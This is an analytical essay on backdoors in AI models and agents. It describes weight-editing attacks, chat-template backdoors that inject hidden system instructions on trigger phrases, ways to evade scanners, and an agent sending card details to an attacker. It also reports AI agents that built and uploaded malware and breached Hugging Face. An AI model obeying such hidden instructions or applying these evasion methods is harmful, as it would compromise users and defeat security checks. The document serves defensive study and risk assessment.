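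A backdoor is not guaranteed to survive, though. Retraining on Swedish signs made Gu and colleagues' road-sign backdoor much weaker but did not remove it. An attack on an agent can also fail if the planted command doesn't match the format the surrounding software expects, and an attacker who hopes to spread through other people's products cannot control that format. When Zeng and colleagues moved one of their backdoored models to an agent format they had not prepared for, it produced the exact action only 40% of the time.

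The most copied models may attract the most scrutiny, making a backdoor in a model's official release more likely to come to light, but this is doubtful for one of its many compressed copies. The case for acting now is good here as long as the action takes little effort. For example, a company can record the source and exact version of each model as it downloads it. Reconstructing that list after a backdoor comes to light will be slow, and may be impossible if the upload has been removed.

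### Attacks are getting cheaper

Microsoft's November method, Lazarus, needs no retraining. It edits a few neurons that have almost no effect on ordinary answers. On one 8-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 example sessions. The model then produced the planted command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never in the ordinary sessions they checked. With equally few examples, the method worked only 51% of the time on a larger model.

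According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, autonomously discovered the central idea in February 2026. They describe this as a "targeted use" of the agent, and people then spent months formalising and testing the method, so the agent did not carry out a whole attack alone. ProjectDiscovery, which used ordinary training, said its backdoored model cost almost nothing to build.

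The possible reward for attackers has risen too. A backdoor affects only a model's output, but when the model drives an agent, that output can be a command that the agent runs. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions. However, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) points out, the success rates above measure how often the model produced a harmless test command, not how often a full attack succeeded. The attacker also has to get write access to the model's weights or persuade people to download an altered copy.

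Falling attack costs justify spending on defenses now only if cost is what has kept attackers away, which is doubtful. Planting a backdoor in a small model was already cheap in 2017, when it took only some photographs and a yellow square. AI agents are also making ordinary malware cheaper, and one built the credential stealer that JFrog found in November.

Falling backdoor costs matter most when easier attacks are also becoming less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that a password stealer costs $50 to make, the cost of a backdoor has fallen from $5,000 to $100, and either would earn a criminal the same amount. The criminal still chooses the stealer. But if scanners stop nine out of ten stealers, each success costs $500 on average, and a backdoor that usually gets through becomes the better choice. The argument from falling costs therefore depends on the argument that attackers move to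 weaker defences.

Defenders can use AI agents as well. Zeng and colleagues used an agent to build a detector that flagged 91.4% of the edited models in their tests without seeing the originals, but it also flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in 10,000 had such a backdoor, a host that scanned 10,000 models could expect about 970 false alarms for the one real case. Comparing a model with its original works better, because ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly while Lazarus changes a few by a lot, but this requires a trustworthy original. Even then, as Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says in Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

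### Where the two sides really part

Both sides accept that backdoors work in tests and that security budgets are limited. Their disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. **What does silence show?** If defenders would probably have noticed attacks by now, the lack of sightings is good evidence that attackers are not interested. If almost nobody is looking, it is poor evidence.

2. **Do published attacks reach attackers?** Microsoft's AI Red Team has a mixed record here. After a year of testing real systems, it reported that some predictions in its earlier list of agent failures had come true and others had proved false. The team also says that tool poisoning, which tampers with the tools an agent relies on, went from a theoretical risk to a live one.

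3. **Do backdoors beat simpler methods?** An attacker has to gain something from a backdoor that a stolen password or a malicious file would not provide more cheaply.

4. **Does early preparation displace other spending?** A specialised backdoor test may use up money that would have gone to fixing known flaws. But Microsoft's advice also includes giving agents fewer permissions, restricting their network access and asking a person to approve risky actions, all of which would limit the damage from attacks that companies already face.

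## What the absence of sightings shows

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker has hidden a trigger in a model's weights. How reassuring that is depends on how many such models there could be and how likely each is to be found. Investigators often find other kinds of malicious models, so some people are clearly examining uploaded models, but most of them are looking for code.

### What investigators find on model-sharing sites

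In 2024, JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that ran hidden, unwanted code on the user's computer when loaded. According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, most seemed to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious". JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses "backdoor" in its general security sense, to mean this hidden code rather than a trigger in a model's weights.

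A year later another security firm, ReversingLabs, found two models that opened a remote connection to an attacker, and named the technique nullifAI. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the site's scanners flagged neither file, partly because of an unusual form of compression. The model ReversingLabs examined looked like a trial of the method, so this may not have been a working campaign.

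The count has grown since then. BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks* gives JFrog's 2026 total as 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. That is about one for every 6,600 of the 3.27 million public repositories Düzgün scanned in November. The ratio is rough because the two counts come from different dates and JFrog's total may again include harmless experiments.

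The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 drew the most attention. It reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed automatic patterns, which is a good reason to distrust the download count too. The Hacker News (2026) describes a possible link to organised crime or espionage. A server used in the campaign had also distributed a program that contacted a control server known from earlier attacks with ValleyRAT, a remote-access tool associated with the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns only "possibly linked".

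In the November 2026 case, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face gave no warning about the agent's later upload, which contained no weights. JFrog still caught it the same day, because an analyst who opened the right file could read what the code did.

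### No confirmed weight-level backdoor

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone with malicious intent releasing or using a whole model or adapter with a trigger planted in its weights, whether through training or direct editing. The closest case is the altered templates that Düzgün reported, but the hidden instructions were in the template, not the weights.

The best evidence from people who looked for backdoors comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoor detection. In the programme's final report, Reese writes that the teams ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. That finding does not rule out a lone attacker who uploaded one obscure model. The report also states that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warns readers not to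 treat this as a guarantee of safety. It dates from January 2026, before Microsoft published Lazarus.

Reese's report describes several cases that come close to a real-world backdoor attack. Spammers have tried to weaken Gmail's spam filter by feeding it misleading examples, which is poisoning without a trigger. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, though little is known about what the changes did. Researchers have uploaded a tampered model under a name resembling a trusted one to show that users could be fooled.

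In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent had a better opportunity than any of these when it broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is some evidence that there was none, because a company can check for tampering by comparing stored files with earlier copies, which is much easier than inspecting an unfamiliar model for triggers. But it covers only changes made through the break-in, not what ordinary users upload.

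Public sites host models with weight-level backdoors, but the known ones come from researchers who label them. Two of the models Microsoft used to test its scanner came from Hugging Face, and both have "backdoor" in their names, a word an attacker could leave out.

### What practitioners say has happened to them

Companies may see attacks that never become public. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. But when the researchers asked what had happened, only five replies described attacks on machine learning. Most of the others were vague, or described data breaches and ordinary intrusions such as hijacked computing power.

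Three of the five replies were about evasion. Two of those described self-driving cars misreading images, but the respondents doubted that anyone had done it on purpose. The other two replies were about poisoning. One gave almost no detail, and the other described employees at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

None of the 139 survey respondents reported a real attack with a backdoor. One had seen a backdoor used in a penetration test, an authorised mock attack. The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 2% of such people had met a real backdoor and recognised it, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The survey is also dated. It came out before Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, a release that helped make it normal to download large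 language models.

More recent figures mostly measure exposure. According to BriefGlance's summary of JFrog's 2026 report, 53% of organisations host models from sources where JFrog has detected malicious payloads, and only 40% have adopted tools for detecting malicious packages. A "source" could be a site as large as Hugging Face, so the 53% figure does not mean that half of organisations have a malicious model. The 2023 survey of 271 practitioners measured access and did not measure attacks.

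Practitioners can only report what they notice, in any case, and sabotage by a backdoored model would be easy to miss.

### How well detectors find backdoors in language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored language models, 45 of which they made themselves, and on 13 clean ones (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner prompts the model to repeat memorised training data and picks out recurring strings. It then tries pieces of those strings as possible triggers and keeps the ten that most disturb the model's output and internal workings. If one of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

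In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms in about one of every 18 such tests, and that error rate would be unworkable for a host with millions of models.

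The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on which kind of harm the defender is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score to detect a fixed response and a separate code-analysis tool to detect insecure code. They note that others could design more scores. Detecting a backdoor that makes an agent send a file to the wrong address might require a new one.

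They also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. Of 12 backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Microsoft's scanner found 83%, BAIT found 77% and ICLScan found 42%. Both rivals did worse than in their original papers. Abad and colleagues likewise found that published defences did worse than reported when re-tested on harder data and stealthier attacks. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, though a popular scanner would soon face such attackers.

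An attacker who had read Microsoft's paper might choose a trigger based on meaning, with no fixed string for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently and varies the sampling much more, but it suggests that the memorised examples are hard to find when the trigger has no fixed wording.

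The scanner is also helped when inexact versions of a trigger work. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner could succeed with an approximate guess. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this.

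Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. Any language model has countless trigger-like habits, such as responding in Spanish when asked, and a scanner that searches for every sudden change in behaviour will find a great many of them. They therefore gave the defender the attacker's goal, but their best method still recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two methods based on optimising prompts never recovered it. The searches kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are other phrases that make a model drop its safety rules.

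Simple triggers are easier to find. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a search that tries candidate words one by one. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. The paper uses the same six models as Hughes and colleagues, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Searches guided by a model's internals have also struggled outside simple cases. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

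Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models. The models' scores on a truthfulness test changed by as much as 10 points, and they became easier to jailbreak. A careful buyer might notice these changes in a model presented as an exact copy of the original, but they would hardly stand out in an abliterated model.

In the TrojAI tests, detection sometimes depended on how reliably the backdoor's trigger worked. Four detectors perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result from the same detectors was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or who has many victims, may accept one that often fails.

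Reese also reports persistent false positives and detectors that overfitted to the models they were trained on. The programme did little testing of language models with more than about seven billion parameters, and it found that weight-based detection became less effective as models grew.

### Adapters and image models

Adapters are a more promising target for detection because they are small. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that inspects only the adapter's weights, without running the model. It was tested on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, all for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The detector was 97% accurate and wrongly flagged under 2% of the clean adapters. If those rates apply to the whole collection, it missed between 7% and 15% of the poisoned ones. That is a good result for a quick check, but it comes from a single base model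 and from poisoned adapters that the researchers made.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before a company deploys them. CrowdStrike sells security software, so its interest in the problem means large vendors may soon sell adapter checks. If many customers run these checks, the chance of discovering a malicious adapter should rise.

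Backdoor detectors are still uneven even for image models, which have been studied for longer. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compares ten detectors on five image datasets. Against one common type of attack, their average accuracy ranged from 52% to 79%, and the paper's own method scored highest. Random guessing would score 50% on an evenly divided set of clean and backdoored models.

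Another approach is to detect the backdoor when it activates. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it runs. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour, and at the best layer of each model the typical probe did so almost perfectly, but the evaluators had examples of the trigger to train on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that worked without such examples, but cautions that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not give the same signal. A probe also has to be running when the attacker uses the trigger, so it cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

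### From silence to a probability

Suppose that *N* backdoored models are in circulation, and that each has an independent chance *p* of someone finding it and reporting it publicly. The probability of hearing nothing is then

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If 50 backdoored models exist and each has a 1% chance of discovery, the probability that none is discovered is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If each has a 10% chance, that probability falls to about 0.005.

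A defender also needs a starting belief about whether backdoored models exist. Suppose the defender thinks it equally likely that there are 50 and that there are none. If there are none, there will be no sightings. If there are 50, and each has an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the probability of no sightings is 0.61. After no sightings, the probability that the 50 exist is therefore 0.61 / (1 + 0.61), or 38%. If the chance of discovery is 10%, that probability falls to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that how much the absence of sightings should reassure a defender can depend heavily on the chance of discovery.

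| Backdoored models, if any | Chance of discovery for each | Probability of silence | Probability that they exist, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.61 | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

The lack of reported sightings is good evidence against a mass campaign. Even if each backdoored model had only a 1% chance of being discovered, 500 of them would very probably have produced at least one report. But the lack of reports is almost no evidence against a single backdoored model aimed at one victim, which is how a government might use a backdoor.

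The chance of discovery is the product of three things: the share of such models that anyone checks, the share of backdoors that the check finds, and the chance that the finder confirms the attack and publishes it. If people check 2% of the models with a detector that finds half the backdoors, and they publish every find, the chance is 1%. They would have to check 20% to reach 10%. Until people use a scanner widely, the absence of sightings is therefore only slightly stronger evidence, even if the scanner has an excellent hit rate. Hugging Face's routine scanners look for malicious code. Confirming a flagged model means recovering the trigger, which Hughes and colleagues' best method did less than half the time. For a careful backdoor in a little-known upload, the chance seems closer to 1% than 10%, and it could be lower. It should be higher for theft than for sabotage, because stolen passwords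 can lead an investigator back to a model that nobody scanned.

The calculation also assumes that discoveries are independent, which may not be true. If one attacker made all 50 models using one method, a single discovery could expose them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone works out the method, and that this would reveal all 50 models. There is then a 90% chance of no sightings even if the models exist, so the absence of sightings lowers the probability that they exist only from 50% to 47%, the same as for a single model. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that the 50 models existed, and each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the absence of sightings would lower that estimate to about 6%.

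Some evidence about attackers does not depend on tools that scan model weights. HiddenLayer traced six earlier uploads with nearly the same malicious loader as the fake OpenAI release. Several had names that suggested modified versions of popular models, including one advertised as "uncensored". Whoever made them could have used the same account and bait to distribute a backdoored model, but delivered malware instead. The AI agent that JFrog reported on did much the same in November. These choices support the view that criminals who want passwords prefer malware because it is simpler. However, the sample is biased, since an account that had quietly uploaded a working backdoor would not have appeared in either firm's report. These cases also provide little evidence about attackers who want something other than passwords.

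A deliberate search would provide much stronger evidence than a lack of reported sightings. Suppose a host scanned its 10,000 most downloaded modified models with a detector that finds half of all backdoors, and found none. It could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6 in 10,000 had one, as long as the detector worked as well on real attackers' backdoors as on researchers'. If the detector also flagged 2% of clean models, the host's staff would have to investigate about 200 false alarms before reaching that conclusion.

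## Chat-template backdoors: from published research to malware

The lack of reported weight-level backdoors is hard to interpret because so few people can check a model's weights. Chat templates are much easier to check. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 came 16 months after Pillar Security published the idea of chat-template backdoors. They are a recent test of whether published backdoor research reaches attackers, and both sides of the debate can cite them.

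### How a template can hold a backdoor

A chat program keeps separate messages from the user and the model, and usually a "system" message in which the operator sets the rules. Before every reply, the program running the model uses the chat template to join these messages into a single text, with markers that show the model who wrote each one.

Templates need some conditional logic, for example to list the available tools only if there are any. An attacker can add a condition that checks the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts an instruction that the chat window doesn't show, placing it at the top of the model's input, where the operator's rules normally go.

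Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, put this in a formula. Let *T* be the original template, *m* the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then produces

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the latest user message contains τ, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds.

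Without the trigger, the model receives the same text and uses the same weights as before, so its behaviour does not change and testing it cannot reveal a template backdoor. By contrast, the backdoored road-sign network of Gu and colleagues lost a little accuracy on ordinary signs. Opening the file can reveal a template backdoor, because the added condition is readable text. The attacker also depends on the model obeying the hidden instruction, since nobody has trained the weights to carry it out.

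### From Pillar's warning to Splunk's search

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025, including a complaint about how the site displayed templates. A repository often holds several compressed versions of a model, each with its own template, but Fogel found that the site showed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean file first and alter the others. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio treated the problem as a vulnerability of its own. Pillar published on 9 July and demonstrated the attack with an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that inserted a malicious script into the web pages it wrote.

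Hugging Face was right in a narrow sense. In 2024 another researcher, Patrick Peng, had shown that a malicious template could run code on the machine that loaded it, and restricting what templates can do fixed that flaw. But Pillar's attack uses only features that every template needs, so there is no bug to patch, and somebody has to judge whether the added text is malicious.

In January 2026 the data-search company Splunk searched for such text in GGUF models on Hugging Face. It counted 156,838 models from more than 2,500 accounts and extracted their templates without downloading the whole files. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and grouping those left roughly 50 templates worth reading. Splunk also compared the template each repository displayed with the one inside the file. The differences were mostly in style or in which program the uploader had in mind. Splunk concluded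 that altered templates were a "plausible but currently unexploited risk" and advised people to keep looking.

That negative result was weaker evidence than it seemed. In April, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories. That is more than 60 times the number Splunk reviewed, in a collection only about 15% larger. The two teams probably defined "distinct" differently. If Splunk's definition was loose enough to reduce thousands of templates to 50, it might also have grouped a template containing ten malicious lines with its clean original.

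### How well the attack works in tests

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented the same idea as new in February. The researchers altered templates so that a model would misclassify any sentence containing a chosen word or phrase. Across nine models, success rates reached 100%. Hugging Face's checks did not flag the altered files, and a language model asked to judge the templates caught only a small fraction of them. If two groups could arrive at the idea separately, an attacker could have too, without reading either paper.

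Fogel's team, from Pillar and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, ran the larger study. They asked 18 models from seven families 500 factual questions each, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the altered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. One model, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The team repeated the test with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run models, and got much the same results, as one would expect when every engine applies the template.

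Individual models varied widely around the average. With the trigger present, the largest Llama model got 0.2% of its answers right, while Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, still got 68% right. Within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models gave wrong answers more often when the trigger was present. Fogel and colleagues think this is because better models follow instructions more faithfully, including hidden ones, but they acknowledge that they have not shown the cause.

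They also tested three models as agents in 3,868 episodes from two sets of standard tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the hidden instruction.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template but no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 3.5% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 15% | 34% |
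| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 7% | 16% |

On AgentDojo, the agents almost never did the attacker's task without the trigger. On the other benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B often chose the attacker's tool even without the trigger, so the backdoor increased how often it did so by less than 20 percentage points.

Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered. One defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it was impractical because it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

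Qwen3-8B resisted the attacks best, though mostly by accident. It reasons at length before acting, and in 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks its reasoning covered only the user's task and left out the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of space for reasoning. Fogel and colleagues expect that a more precise instruction would close much of the gap.

In a more realistic test, the researchers gave a shopping agent an altered chat template that reacted to a checkout form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake customer's card details to their server and then completed the purchase normally.

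### Five models in November 2026

Düzgün scanned 3.27 million repositories on 26 November and found GGUF files in 226,310 of them. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) explains that the scan read the beginning and end of each GGUF file and examined 572,184 templates without running them. After Düzgün removed research samples and security tests by hand, five malicious models remained, from the accounts Mir2k and timdedid.

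| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two "uncensored" models | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Trigger | None | The words "What is" in the user's message |
| What has to happen next | The user runs a command that the model prints | An agent that can run commands obeys a hidden instruction |
| What the victim gets | A Windows trojan | Unknown |

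On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the other two. Their models worked normally, but each file had a trojan attached at the end, where programs that run models never read. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made each model begin every reply with a command. If a user ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

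Mir2k's altered template affected every reply, so the models had no trigger and the command was in plain view. This was file-borne malware rather than a backdoor, and the chat template was its lure.

The timdedid models did contain a backdoor. When a user's message included "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it. Düzgün notes that this follows the pattern Fogel and colleagues measured. Using such a common phrase made the backdoor harder to hide, but the attacker didn't have to get a special phrase in front of the victim.

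The timdedid attack may not have worked very often. It used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Fogel and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model several times larger as an agent, and it followed the attacker's instruction in fewer than one case in five. They did not test the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the attacker's instruction was different, so this is only a guess about timdedid.

### How solid the sighting is

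The sighting rests mainly on one researcher's work. Local Model Watch labelled its article unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not officially backed the findings. KIberblick independently checked the copy at Ollama, which had 173 downloads, and found that the model file's digital fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published. The match proves that the file was real and publicly available, but it does not confirm what the template does, because KIberblick looked only at the file's listing and did not download the model.

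*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for breaching its content policy. This is weaker confirmation than an admission that the files were malicious, because all five models were advertised as uncensored or abliterated, which may have been the breach. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the site's struggle to apply its content policy to such models, and reports that it hosted more than 6,500 of them in July and still had many in November. Since so many stayed up, Hugging Face probably removed these five because of Düzgün's report.

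A trojan that steals passwords leaves little doubt about Mir2k's intent. The evidence is less complete for timdedid, the case that used a trigger, because Düzgün could not recover the script that the agent was supposed to run. Malicious intent is still likely, because ThreatRoundup describes the website that hosted the script as compromised, and an authorised tester would be unlikely to use somebody else's hacked site.

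No victim is known. The five models had 1,502 downloads when Düzgün scanned them, 2,428 a day later and, Faisal reports, 2,807 the day after that. Nearly all of the first day's increase went to Mir2k's models, so over 1,000 of their 1,946 downloads came before the scan. Many of those early downloaders probably got the trojan without the instruction that would have led them to start it. The rest would still have had to run an odd-looking command on a Windows machine. In timdedid's case, a victim would have needed an agent with permission to run commands and a model that obeyed.

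Five models in 226,310 GGUF repositories is about 2 per 100,000, and the three with a trigger are just over 1 per 100,000. These are minimum figures because, as Fogel and colleagues warn, an attacker who expects inspection can disguise the added condition from a scanner that looks for familiar patterns.

The November scan also supports Splunk's earlier conclusion. Mir2k and timdedid uploaded their models ten months after Splunk's search, so Splunk could not have found them. Düzgün examined far more templates and found no malicious model dating back to January. Unless someone had deleted earlier malicious models or disguised them well, Splunk was probably right about the risk at the time, though it had read too few templates to be sure.

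### What each side can claim

The attackers chose the variant that requires no machine learning, which is the most useful fact for those who want to defend against observed attacks first. Both accounts were publishing complete models and could have put a backdoor in the weights, but they edited a text template instead, and the more popular campaign used no trigger. Both campaigns used ordinary malicious commands to do the damage, so a company that stops users and agents from running unknown commands would have blocked either one without knowing anything about templates. ThreatRoundup reported that in the same week JFrog caught the AI agent that was uploading a plain credential stealer.

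This argument is weaker than it appears because Düzgün searched only templates and the unread space at the end of files. The scan would have missed an attacker who changed only the weights. No one knows whether the weights of these five models are clean. Düzgün's tool can remove the malicious template and the trojan, but it would leave any backdoor in the weights.

Advocates of early preparation can point out that researchers had accurately described the method, including the hijacking of an agent's tools. Defenders had ample time to start checking templates, since the first timdedid upload came exactly 500 days after Pillar's publication. However, nobody can show that the attackers got the idea from the research.

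A malware scanner would probably have missed these models. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and scanners for unsafe model files raised no alert on the live files, even though two contained a trojan. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and many language models are larger. This undercuts the advice to buy a malware scanner first. A scanner is still worth having for more common malware, but it needs a template check alongside it.

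That check can take very little effort, because Fogel and colleagues released a free tool that compares the template in a downloaded file with the original developer's. The tool suits abliterated models particularly well, because abliteration changes a model's weights but usually doesn't require changing its template. Many companies customise templates for legitimate purposes, so a host that flagged every difference would be overwhelmed by false alarms. A company that runs only a few models can avoid the problem, because the common programs let it replace the template in the file with one it has already reviewed.

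The sighting also provides the rate that was missing from the earlier calculation of what a scan is worth. Suppose a company downloads GGUF models at random, a check catches every altered template, and each one missed would cost $2 million. At a rate of 5 in 226,310, the check is worth about $44 per model. If only one missed template in ten led to a successful attack, the check would be worth about $4, still more than an automatic text comparison should cost. But companies don't download at random, and one that uses uncensored models from unknown accounts faces a much higher risk.

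None of this gives a similar figure for weight-level backdoors. One person with a scanner found the altered templates five days after the first upload, but no comparable search of weights is possible yet. The case shows that attackers will use a published technique when it is easy and helps them deliver malware they already know how to make. The quick takedown supports waiting more strongly if preparing would have taken a lot of time or money.

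## Older academic attacks that reached attackers, and some that did not

The altered chat templates appeared on Hugging Face 16 months after Pillar Security published the idea. Other attacks that began as papers or conference talks have taken from a few weeks to three decades to reach attackers. Some famous research attacks still have no confirmed malicious use.

These six did cross over:

| Technique | First published | First known malicious use | Lag | Attacker | What changed in between |
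|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 collisions | 2004 | Flame, found in May 2012 | 8 years or less | Probably a state | Better collision methods |
| Dual_EC weakness | 2007 | Juniper's firewalls, altered in 2012 and exposed in 2015 | 5 years | Unknown, probably a state | Someone gained access to Juniper's code |
| Compiler backdoor | 1984 | XcodeGhost, 2015 | 31 years | Unknown | Developers began getting their tools from strangers online |
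| BadUSB | 2014 | FIN7's mailed drives, reported in March 2020 | Nearly 6 years | Criminal gang | Shops sold ready-made devices |
| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | Packages that stole system files | Under a month | Unknown copycats | Very little except publicity |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Scam advertisement, December 2025 | Nearly 3 years | Scammers | AI systems began reading and acting on web pages |

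The dates are approximate. Investigators often know only when they found an attack, which may be years after it began, and an obscure earlier case could shorten any of these lags.

### Two attacks that probably took a state

MD5 is a formula that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. A digital signature normally covers the fingerprint, so if two files share one, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Researchers learned to make such pairs in 2004. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) used this weakness to forge a web certificate. They obtained an ordinary certificate from a certificate authority, one of the companies whose signatures browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They then moved its signature to a second certificate with the same fingerprint, which let them vouch for any website. They report that all major browsers trusted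 it.

In *MD5 considered harmful today*, a mailing-list summary of the work, Finney (2008) reports that the computation ran on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Six certificate authorities were still using MD5. Of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected, about 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. RapidSSL's owner responded within a day.

The 2008 certificate was a demonstration, and the first known malicious use was Flame, an espionage program found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain that Flame intercepted Windows Update traffic and used a forged signature to infect the machines. So Windows still accepted an MD5-based signature more than three years after the public demonstration.

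Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 certificate, found that Flame's makers had used an unknown variant of the published attack rather than copying it. In a statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, he said that the variant's design "required world-class cryptanalysis". eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* reports his view that its development may have started before June 2009, when his own team's method became public. The research was therefore an accurate warning to defenders, but not the source of these attackers' method. Stevens could distinguish the variant from the published attack only because he had written forensic software that detects such forgeries.

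The Juniper case also began with a public warning. Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict, and NIST had adopted Dual_EC as a method of generating them. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Many cryptographers suspected that the US National Security Agency had kept such a secret. Juniper Networks nevertheless used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies rely on to protect private connections.

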